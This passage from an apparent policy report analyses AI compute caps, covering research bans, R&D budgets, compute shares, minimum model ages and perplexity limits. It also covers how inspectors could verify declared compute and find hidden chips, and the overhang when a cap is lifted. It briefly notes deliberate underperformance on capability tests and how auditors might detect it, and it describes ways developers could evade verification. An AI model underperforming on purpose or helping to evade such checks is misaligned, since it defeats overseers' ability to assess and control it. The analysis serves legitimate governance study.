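|---|---|---|
| New architecture or optimiser | From a paper, open code or a former employee | Engineers and some test runs |
| Method that works best at large scale | The same way | A large cluster |
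| Better training data | By collecting its own, or partly through distillation | Data sources, or access to the stronger model |
| Practice tasks for reinforcement learning | From vendors, or by building them | Compute for the trial and error |
| Software tuned to particular chips | From open code | The same chips |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data could explain most of what people call algorithmic progress, though architectures get more attention. Datasets are harder to pass on to other developers than equations are. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that China's independent labs distil because they lack data of their own, while the country's technology giants can use data from their other products.

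Distillation lets a rival avoid some of these barriers. When Anthropic buys expensive data and runs months of reinforcement learning, the results show up in Claude's answers, which a rival can record without seeing the data. Distillation therefore matters more for the spread of capability than its modest effect on any one benchmark suggests. Ho and others doubt that copying alone can produce good reasoning across many kinds of task, so the rival probably still has to do some reinforcement learning itself.

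Gains made under scarcity can also be too specialised to spread. DeepSeek now runs V4 on Huawei chips. Any work it does to adapt to those chips would greatly help other Chinese labs but do almost nothing for an American lab with as many Nvidia chips as it wants.

### Why cheaper capability also helps the leader

When a method lowers the cost of reaching a given capability, more developers can afford to reach it. Epoch calls this the access effect. The same method also lets the developer with the most resources reach a higher capability with the compute it already has, which Epoch calls the performance effect.

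Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25. The next table gives their effective compute after three kinds of improvement.

| Improvement | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10-fold |
| Public method, worth 2 at any scale | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 10-fold |
| Public method, worth 4 to the leader and 2 to the follower | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 20-fold |
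| Distillation, worth 4 to the follower | 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 2.5-fold |

A public method leaves the gap between leading developers and the rest unchanged or widens it. Epoch expects DeepSeek's main innovations to keep working at unprecedented scales, so they should help the largest American labs at least as much as anyone. RAND points out that a country with more chips can apply an efficiency gain to all of them, including those used to serve customers. Distillation does close the gap, because the leader has no stronger model to distil.

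In every row but the first, the follower still gains capabilities it couldn't reach before. That should matter to a regulator who worries about many actors having dangerous models, even if the leader is further ahead than before.

A cap changes who benefits from a more efficient method. Without a cap, a leader that finds one has a reason to train an even larger model, since each FLOP now achieves more. Epoch reports that compute spending rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms were improving. A leader already at its cap can use the better method but can't add compute to exploit it, while a follower well below the cap can do both. A follower the cap doesn't cover can even pass the leader's limit as it acquires chips. So a cap weakens the performance effect more than the access effect. This is a real drawback, but methods would have spread without a cap too, so only the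 extra methods that a cap brings about count against it.

### Can a gain be both secret and widespread?

Critics worry both that efficiency gains will be hidden from regulators and that they will spread to rivals, but for any one method, a longer period of secrecy worsens the first problem and eases the second. If algorithms improve threefold a year and each improvement stays secret for seven months, as long as it took academics to approach AlphaFold 2, the discoverer's hidden advantage at any moment is about 1.9-fold. If each improvement stays secret for two years, the advantage grows to ninefold, but rivals wait two years for each method.

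DeepSeek is a clear example of efficiency gains spreading. It lowered costs for other developers by publishing its methods, and American officials could read the papers on the same day as Chinese engineers, so they could learn how V3 worked without inspecting a data centre. However, the 61-fold differences in efficiency between developers suggest that some knowledge takes a long time to spread, or that some developers are slow to use what is freely available.

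Distillation is a partial exception to the trade-off. A lab can keep its training method secret and still lower its rivals' costs, because they can train on the outputs its customers see. Theft is another exception, since a stolen method reaches one competitor and nobody else. In both cases the regulator may know less than the rival, and the critics' two worries can add up.

But labs can limit some of this leakage by hiding their models' reasoning, closing suspicious accounts or keeping their best models for internal use. Anthropic's measures might cost it 5% to 7% of revenue, according to Hindustan Times. A lab under a compute cap would have more reason to accept that loss, because it could no longer rely on outspending whoever copied it.

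## Which kinds of cap leave the least room for unseen competition?

A regulator who limits only compute may miss competition in other areas, and most of the detailed designs published in 2025 and 2026 are meant to address this. Some combine a compute limit with restrictions on research. Others limit which models may do research, or how good a new model may be.

### A ceiling on training runs with a research ban

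*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes the strictest design. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades.

Under their agreement, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. (One H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the same performance as one H100.)

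These limits fit together fairly well for runs at the ceiling, but less well for smaller runs that require approval. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they would need almost seven years to reach the ceiling. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in only 24 days, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could carry out some runs that require approval.

Better algorithms would soon weaken this arrangement. Scher and colleagues assume the usual threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year. To keep restricting capabilities to the same degree, the coalition would have to cut the chip limit from 16 to about 5 after one year and 2 after two. After three years the limit would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to start monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

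They therefore also want to ban research that advances general-purpose AI or weakens verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. A ceiling on training runs alone would not restrict this research, since all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10^24 FLOP to develop.

The agreement also gives inspectors an indirect way to detect banned research. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules. This check is useful because a secret method brings little advantage until somebody trains a model with it. But nobody checks training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and at least half of the innovations Barnett studied would have fitted under that level.

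The agreement leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that this is safe only if no existing model can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research. Otherwise governments would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive. That condition seems less likely to hold now than it did in 2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

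### A yearly budget for research, with a tax

felipecalerof proposes a cap on each company's yearly R&D compute. It would count all operations, including failed runs, rather than money spent or hours of chip time, which are easier to manipulate. The proposal also includes a ceiling on single runs, which would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model. This ceiling would also provide some protection against false reports, since a huge training run is harder to pass off as customer service than many small experiments are.

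Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with the R&D compute they use. The post reserves the hard limit for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as losing control of a model, and uses the tax for harms that grow more gradually. Companies could also earn a larger allowance by showing that they can manage faster progress safely.

The tax makes the inspector's job harder. Suppose compute is capped at 100 units, with no tax on the first 50, a 20% tax on the cost of the next 25 and a 60% tax on the last 25. If an inspector thinks a company that used 60 units used 78, the mistake matters little for enforcing the cap, because both figures are below it. But it would more than triple the company's tax bill, from the cost of 2 units to the cost of 6.8. Disagreements about what counts as research would therefore change tax bills, even for companies well below the cap.

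Both the cap and the tax also depend on what counts as one company. In this example, a company using 100 units would pay tax equal to the cost of 20 units. Two sister companies using 50 units each would pay nothing, and each could double its use before reaching its cap. The post acknowledges that the regulator would need some way to add up the use of related companies.

The post suggests that limits might eventually have to cover the whole field, because methods spread between developers. It also warns that a cap that holds back only the leaders would let others catch up. Competition between the leading labs might then slow while the number of labs a regulator had to watch increased.

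### Minimum shares for customers and published safety work

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers the American government four options. The simplest would pause the development of more capable models by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting version would require 70% of compute to go to outside customers and 25% to safety research with published results, leaving 5% for everything else, including training and ordinary research.

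Compute counts towards the 70% only if the company can show that the customer it served exists and received the output. So when the evidence is unclear, the company has less room for research.

Compute used for customers could still help some research. An outside firm could use a company's models to generate training data and sell it back, or the company could train on records of customers' conversations. The proposal would therefore have companies agree to do neither. Even small amounts matter because the research allowance is only 5% of a company's total compute. If 1% of the compute used for customers ended up helping research, the company would gain the equivalent of 0.7% of its total compute, which is 14% of its research allowance.

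Even experts often can't tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish all results and code from the safety share by default. A company that used this share for ordinary research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would see the unedited records and could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design.

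Companies might respond by keeping their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The proposal is therefore to start with a 5% minimum safety share, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and to raise it as it becomes clear which exceptions work. The proposal's own modelling assumes that a 25% safety share would contribute as much to capabilities as spending another 5% of compute on them directly. Half of the remaining progress would then come from research that anyone could read.

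Companies could still increase their research compute by buying more chips. Cutting research from 60% to 5% of a company's compute would reduce its research compute twelvefold. But if its stock of chips then grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock has been growing, 5% of the new total would match the old amount after about two years. This makes the rule less effective at slowing research, but it pushes competition towards data centres, which inspectors can count. A fixed limit in FLOP would avoid the problem but also remove this visible way to compete.

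### Keeping the newest models out of research

As an alternative to minimum shares, the AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Amodei's proposal of 30 November has the same aim, but would make companies wait only 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait.

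These rules do not limit compute. Researchers can keep experimenting and training, and they can use older models as much as they like. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the best model already in use will be only slightly behind the new one. The shorter the wait, the smaller the gap will usually be.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models on 9 November, 48 days later. If models kept appearing at that rate, a 14-day wait would leave the company's researchers one release behind for part of the time, a 60-day wait would always leave them at least one behind, and the nine-month rule would leave them five or six behind. These numbers are only illustrative, because training ends some time before release and not every release advances the frontier.

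An auditor can easily check a model's age if the company keeps honest training records, but it is harder to check what the model is doing. Anthropic's commitment covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" but exempts safety and security work (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt. The AI Futures Project would rather have no exceptions than complicated ones that companies can exploit, and suggests leaving safety research to the published share.

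The nine-month rule would probably give independent researchers a chance to test a model before it starts helping to build its successor. Companies make money by selling their newest models, so they would probably release each one before they could use it for research. At present, a model often does research inside a company for months before the public sees it. A wait of 14 days is probably too short to change this.

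### Limiting how well a model predicts text

A regulator could also limit the result of training, regardless of how the developer achieved it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go beyond a limit until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

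Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token in the text, OpenAI takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to that token coming next, then averages the results. This average is called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to about 50%.

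The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. An upgraded model that scored about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure for limiting hidden competition because it reflects a model's improvement whatever the cause. Measuring training compute won't reveal a secret algorithm that halves the compute needed, but if the developer uses that algorithm to train a better model, the improvement will show in the model's perplexity score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration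 seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

The measure misses most of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki himself says that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The limit would close off hidden progress in pretraining methods, but a developer at the limit could still compete through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which a limit on single training runs also leaves open.

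Comparing companies is also difficult. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tests its models on a fixed collection of its own code, and other developers train on different mixtures of data. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens and has an average score of 0.80 per token, where lower is better, while another splits it into 200 and has an average of 0.95. The second model predicts the whole file better despite its worse average, because its scores add up to 190 and the first model's add up to 200. Measuring per character instead of per token solves this problem, but someone still has to choose a fair text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

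Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be a poor basis for choosing between models. This casts some doubt on small differences in score and is a reason not to treat 0.701 as safe and 0.699 as dangerous, but it doesn't undermine the broad trend from GPT-3.5 to today's models.

A limit also gives developers a reason to want a bad score, when they would normally want a good one. The AI Futures Project considers a similar problem for tests of research ability. It thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested skill and having AI systems review the company's work.

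For now, nobody could enforce Pachocki's proposal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't name an initial limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he also didn't say who would decide whether monitoring had improved enough. Amodei's fifth principle for legislation is similar in structure and about as vague. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it as letting governments block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

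### What inspectors would need to know

The designs differ a great deal in what they require inspectors to see:

| Design | Main channels left open | What an inspector must see |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: ceiling on runs and research ban | Running existing models; research on small clusters | Where chips are, what they run, which methods developers use and what researchers work on |
| felipecalerof: R&D budget, tax and ceiling on runs | Research reported as customer service; discoveries made elsewhere | All compute by purpose, added up across related companies |
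| AI Futures Project: minimum shares | Methods found with the remaining 5%; buying more chips | Who received the outputs, and whether safety results are public |
| AI Futures Project and Amodei: minimum age for research models | Older models, human researchers and more compute | When each model finished training and what work it does inside the company |
| Pachocki: limit on perplexity | Reasoning, reinforcement learning and heavier inference | The model's score on a private test before post-training |

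None of these caps closes every channel for unseen competition. The agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest, but only because inspectors would monitor researchers as well as machines. Among the domestic proposals, minimum shares probably leave the least room for hidden work without being too burdensome, because 95% of a company's compute must either serve outside customers or produce published results. That judgement depends on whether auditors can verify the shares.

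### Checking the compute that companies declare

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. An inspector has to check that developers are telling the truth about the compute use they declare, and also that they haven't left anything out. The paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It identifies six methods:

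| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; some chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data sent match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the site's total | Needs new sensors and a separate trusted cluster |
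| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Sites or projects that nobody declared | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

To make a declared training run checkable, the developer could store copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the code and data used between them. An inspector would pick some of the stretches of training between copies at random, rerun them on a cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match. If 5% of the stretches were false, a random check of 60 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. The inspector wouldn't need to repeat the whole run, and the model and data could stay inside a secure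 facility.

She then compares the total with the site's capacity. If 20,000 H100s could have performed 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year but the declared work accounts for only 1.6 × 10^26, the operator has to explain the difference. The chips may have been idle or used inefficiently, so a gap isn't proof of a violation.

A strict cap requires much more accurate accounting than a loose one. A 1% error at this site amounts to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only about 2% of a 10^26 cap but nearly enough for two training runs at the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Under their cap, inspectors would have to know what kind of work the chips were doing, because compute totals alone would leave too much room for error.

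Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually become confident in this kind of verification, with each of the six methods providing meaningful evidence on its own. But developers could probably get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, so verification would depend mostly on people for the next few years.

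The AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside American companies, backed by government enforcement, would be enough for domestic rules. It considers companies unlikely to tamper physically with their own data centres. A government that wants to cheat on a treaty has far more resources, so the project wants reliable hardware checks for any agreement between the United States and China.

### Searching for undeclared chips

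Inspectors also need to find chips that nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues propose that governments combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, tips from insiders and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. But a coalition that tracked only new chips would miss those already sold, and each side would assume the other was hiding some.

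For *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for an international agreement, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also estimates that a covert project might hold about 500,000 H100-equivalents when there were 200 million worldwide, or 0.25% of the total. The unlocated 1.5% shouldn't be treated as the covert project's share, since 1.5% of 200 million would be 3 million chips, six times the project's estimated holding. Both estimates are forecasts about a search that nobody has tried.

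Whether 500,000 chips would be a serious problem depends on how much training everyone else is allowed to do. At 30% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, where legal training runs stop at 10^24 FLOP, the covert project could match the largest legal run in about two hours and would have by far the most training compute in the world. This is why Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

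A looser rule would leave the covert project far behind. If developers could use 5% of 200 million chips for capabilities research, they would have 10 million between them, 20 times as many as the covert project. Even a single large company would probably have more than the covert project. A strict cap therefore requires a nearly perfect search for hidden chips, while a moderate cap can work even if the search makes a few mistakes. But a moderate cap also leaves legal developers enough compute to make rapid progress themselves.

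A search for large numbers of chips also misses people working on algorithms. Half a million chips are easier to find because they need power, buildings and staff, but a small research group might need only the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

### Seeing the research itself

To know whether methods are improving, an inspector has to learn what researchers are doing. One option is to give an auditor roughly the same access as an employee, including to internal messages, experiments and staff. Amodei calls such auditors embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some. METR's finding that AI nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn things with a company's cooperation that they could not learn from satellite pictures or electricity bills.

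Anthropic's postponed training run illustrates the problem auditors are supposed to solve. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run start. It also notes that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO filings. False statements there carry legal penalties, so Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something. That is useful evidence, but an auditor inside the company could have checked the original schedule and seen what the staff did instead.

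Interviews are another option, and the number of people is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to ban. Interviewing 10,000 people once a year would take 40 interviews each working day. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies and could offer protection to anyone willing to report a violation.

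A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99% for a project with 500 people, 63% for one with 100 and 18% for one with 20. The real chance per person is unknown, and colleagues in a small, loyal group would probably be less likely to report one another. Personnel checks therefore work best against large projects, which inspectors are already most likely to find through the chips they use.

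Publication could help with smaller projects. *Plan A* calls for developers to make all AI research public. An auditor could then ask for the published result of every experiment in the compute records, without having to decide whether the research was dangerous. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research that their competitors could immediately use.

Publishing all research also spreads better methods at once, including to groups that might build dangerous models with a few chips. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk and recommends publishing everything only as part of an international agreement. For domestic rules, it recommends publishing only safety research, because publishing the rest would give American methods to Chinese developers who were under no similar limit. The project adds that this concern matters less if Chinese companies will steal the methods anyway.

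### Intrusive rules and mistaken auditors

Many people will object to governments interviewing scientists and telling them what they may study. Scher and colleagues concede that research restrictions are normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the monitoring they propose. But they argue that the restrictions would affect few people outside AI, and that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Shared international control and clear limits on inspectors' powers would reduce the danger of abuse. They also argue that carrying on as now is more dangerous to freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system.

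The comparison with nuclear research is only partly reassuring. Governments can restrict work on nuclear weapons partly because it needs rare materials, while an AI researcher can test many ideas on a few chips. The American government's failure to control the RSA encryption algorithm may be a closer parallel. The argument about concentrated power is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is fairly likely soon. People who doubt this would be accepting a real loss of freedom to prevent a loss they consider unlikely.

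Less drastic rules need less intrusive checks. An auditor checking that 70% of a company's compute went to outside customers doesn't need to know what any researcher is thinking about, though she may still come across trade secrets and customers' private data. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by limiting checks to very large projects and using equipment that can confirm a claim without revealing the underlying data. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for some audits, since the company can erase their memory afterwards.

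Auditors can also be wrong or biased, and this matters most when the rule depends on their judgement. The AI Futures Project's fourth option would require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a set level, perhaps 1% a month. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would average their estimates. The project considers this the best system in principle because it would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down.

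It is also the hardest to check. A company with a true risk of 3% a month would have a 69% chance of getting through a year without a disaster, so the government could learn little from a good record about whether the assessors' estimate of 1% had been right. Averaging several estimates helps if the assessors make different mistakes, but not if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. The project also expects companies to pressure assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use a subjective rating to punish a company it disliked.

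Its reply is to start with rules that leave less to judgement. If a company must use 70% of its compute for outside customers and uses only 50%, an official who wants to overlook the shortfall has to ignore a number. Auditors could still misclassify some of the work, but another auditor could find the mistake by checking the same records. The project recommends testing a safety share of 5% to 20% before any emergency, partly to work out which results companies should have to publish.

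## What builds up under a cap, and what happens when it is lifted?

Even a perfectly enforced cap would probably end eventually, and developers might then catch up very quickly. The size of this potential jump, or overhang, is measured in orders of magnitude of training compute and depends on what kept growing while the cap was in force.

### Resuming or catching up

In the two simple models from AI Impacts, developers either resume their old rate of progress, and stay behind for good, or catch up with where they would have been. Suppose training runs would have grown fivefold each year, and a cap holds them at their starting size for two years:

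| Years since the cap began | No cap | Progress resumes at the old rate | Developers catch up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (the cap ends) | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 | 25 | 625 |

In the last column, training runs grow 125-fold in a single year. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where. If somebody had trained a model in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4, it might have been nearly as good as GPT-4, which would mean that compute matters most and developers can catch up. If it would have been much worse, developers also need the methods and experience that come from working up to that size. A developer will do a 10^28 FLOP run better if it did a 10^27 FLOP run the year before.

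Full recovery is also unlikely because better models help a developer make further progress. They bring in revenue, investors, researchers and useful data, and they help with the research itself. A developer that has gone two years without better models has missed some of these benefits, however many chips it has.

An overhang causes a jump only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody evades it. A cap could end suddenly because it had an expiry date, because a court struck it down, or because a new government feared that a foreign rival was ahead. AI Impacts suggests raising the cap gradually instead. If the compute available after two years were 25 times the cap, and the regulator then raised the cap tenfold a year while the technology kept improving fivefold a year, the gap would take about four and a half years to close.

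### What piles up under each kind of limit

An overhang can include only what already exists when the cap ends, so it doesn't include the results of experiments that the cap prevented. Its size and type therefore depend on what the government limits.

| Limit | What developers have but can't fully use | What they can use at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on single training runs | Chips beyond what one run may use; methods that pay off only in large runs | Methods that work in small runs; heavier inference |
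| Cap on hardware owned | Money, but not the chips it could buy | Any method that suits the chips they have |
| Yearly budget for R&D compute | Chips that serve customers in the meantime | Methods that took little compute to find |
| Minimum age for models that do research | Their newest models | Chips, methods and older models |
| Pause on software, with chips unrestricted | Chips, and methods they know but may not use | Approved methods |

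Developers would use the chips in the first and third rows to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Moving those chips to a large training run would lose them some revenue, but they could do it quickly. A company that had to limit research to 5% of its compute, and then went back to 60%, would have 12 times as much compute for research without buying more chips.

Better algorithms add less to the jump when a cap is lifted if developers can already use them under the cap. Suppose training runs are capped for two years, efficiency improves threefold a year, and every new method works in small runs. Developers use the methods straight away, so the effective compute of their largest runs rises ninefold during the cap. When the cap ends, they use 25 times as much compute. The total increase in effective compute is 225-fold, the same as it would have been without the cap, but only the 25-fold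 increase comes when the cap is lifted.

Methods whose advantage grows with compute make the jump in effective compute bigger when a cap is lifted. The Transformer's advantage over older networks roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. If researchers found a method with the same pattern during the cap, using 25 times more compute afterward would also make its advantage about 2.6 times as large. Effective compute, measured against the old method, would rise about 66-fold. Nobody could check this figure in advance, because no one would have run the method at that scale.

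### How much compute would be waiting after two years?

What builds up under a cap, and what happens when it is lifted, depends mostly on whether developers keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year up to December 2027, slower than the recent 3.3-fold. At the other extreme, developers might stop increasing their spending. The only gain would then come from chips that do more for the same price.

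| What continues during the cap | Growth per year | Compute available for a run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that would have supported fivefold larger runs | 5 | 25 times the cap |
| World's stock of AI chips, recent rate | 3.3 | 11 times |
| World's stock, AI 2027 forecast | 2.25 | 5.1 times |
| OpenAI's stock, Epoch AI estimate | 2.2 | 4.8 times |
| Better price-performance only | 1.3 | 1.7 times |

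So the same two-year cap could leave an overhang of between about 0.2 and 1.4 orders of magnitude. The middle rows assume that the largest run grows in step with the stock of chips. A developer in a hurry could also give one run a larger share of its chips. Because final runs use so little of R&D compute, this might make the run up to another ten times larger, but developers could do the same without a cap.

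If a cap had limited hardware, developers who could afford more chips would still have to order them, find the electricity and put up the buildings once it ended. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time this takes. AI Impacts' definition of an overhang counts only what developers could do quickly, so by that definition a hardware cap leaves a smaller overhang.

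A long cap may also slow the chip industry. felipecalerof argues that a six-month pause would not affect hardware progress, but a five-year cap on R&D compute would reduce demand for chips. Lower demand would slow improvement, because chipmakers improve partly by making more chips and spread their costs over large volumes. If price-performance improved by 15% a year instead of 30%, chips would offer twice as much performance per dollar after five years, instead of 3.7 times as much.

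The post is right that the size of this effect is uncertain. A cap on training runs would still let companies buy chips for inference, and customers already want more computing than the industry can supply, so demand for chips might hardly fall. It would fall more under a hardware cap, which limits how many chips developers can buy.

### Has progress jumped after a ban on another technology?

If overhangs were common, they should appear in other technologies. A technology would improve steadily, stall because of a war or a law, and then jump ahead once the obstacle was gone. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of cost, output and performance.

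He found one partial example, the land speed record. Apart from one new record in 1947, progress stopped from 1939 until 1963. Engines kept improving during that time, especially jet engines for military aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years, then levelled off without quite reaching the old trend. Nobody had hurried to try a jet engine earlier because few people were spending much money on fast cars.

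Other graphs showed a pause and then a catch-up that a cap hadn't caused. Optical cables, for example, stopped improving for a while because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Prohibition in the United States had a clear beginning in 1920 and a clear end in 1933, and manufacturing in other industries improved in the meantime. Heninger couldn't find good data on the cost of alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

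Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules pushed costs up. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold. They don't expect costs to catch up fully with the 1960s trend, which would make reactors a million times cheaper if extended to the present.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, but they replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. Investors and researchers also leave a field that a government closes, and researchers are slow to return. Finally, makers of the key input may lose a big customer. Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so losing them mattered little, but AI is one of the main uses for graphics processors.

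Warships between the world wars are a closer parallel in one respect, because rival powers had agreed to limit a weapon they all wanted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped them from building new battleship fleets, and its limits expired at the end of 1936. Between 1940 and 1945, the recorded tonnage of the American navy grew from about 2.0 million to 11.3 million. The United States built 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers. Most of the carriers were small, and they were built for aircraft that had improved a great deal while the treaty was in force.

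The American naval buildup is weak evidence of an overhang. The United States was fighting a world war and would have built a huge fleet with or without an earlier treaty. Heninger found a similar pattern in perhaps one other navy, Italy's, and concluded that the tonnage data were unreliable. They mix warships with supply vessels, and ships in service with ships in reserve, and some figures seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

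The treaty years are better evidence that rivals look for ways around a limit. American engineers got more performance out of ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weight, and Japan left the treaty.

Heninger concludes that AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump. His evidence is weak because very few technologies have stopped for an outside reason and then started again, so his search could have missed jumps even if they are common. None of his examples involved a company that kept buying the key input throughout the ban, as AI developers would under a cap on training runs.

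### When a short pause leaves less time

A pause can be worthwhile even if developers later catch up completely, depending on when it happens. felipecalerof describes a "critical window", a range of capability in which models are not yet dangerous but are close enough for researchers to learn what they need. In this window, safety researchers can test their ideas on models similar to the dangerous ones, and can use AI to help with the work. The aim of slowing down should be to spend more useful time in this window.

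Here is an invented example. Capability rises by one point a month, and the critical window runs from 20 to 30 points. A six-month pause stops progress completely, after which developers improve by 1.5 points a month until they are back on the old trend. (The post itself expects them to recover only part of the lost ground.)

| Policy | Enters the window | Leaves the window | Months in the window |
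|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 20 | Month 30 | 10 |
| Six-month pause from month 0 | Month 20 | Month 30 | 10 |
| Six-month pause from month 10 | Month 22.7 | Month 30 | 7.3 |
| Six-month pause from month 25 | Month 20 | Month 34.3 | 14.3 |
| Half speed throughout the window | Month 20 | Month 40 | 20 |

The pause in the second row achieves nothing because developers have caught up by month 18. In the third row, they are still catching up when they reach the window, so they go through it faster than they would have without a pause. This is the danger of what felipecalerof calls "snapback". If progress instead resumed at its old rate, the pause from month 10 would delay the whole window by six months and leave it ten months long.

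The post uses this reasoning against the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. AI Impacts agrees that time is worth more when AI is close to dangerous capabilities. But nobody knows when that period is, and people may not recognise it when they are in it. This is felipecalerof's main reason for preferring limits that a regulator can adjust to a single pause on a fixed date. A full pause could still be right if danger appears very suddenly, or if the work needed during that period takes more time than any slowdown could provide.

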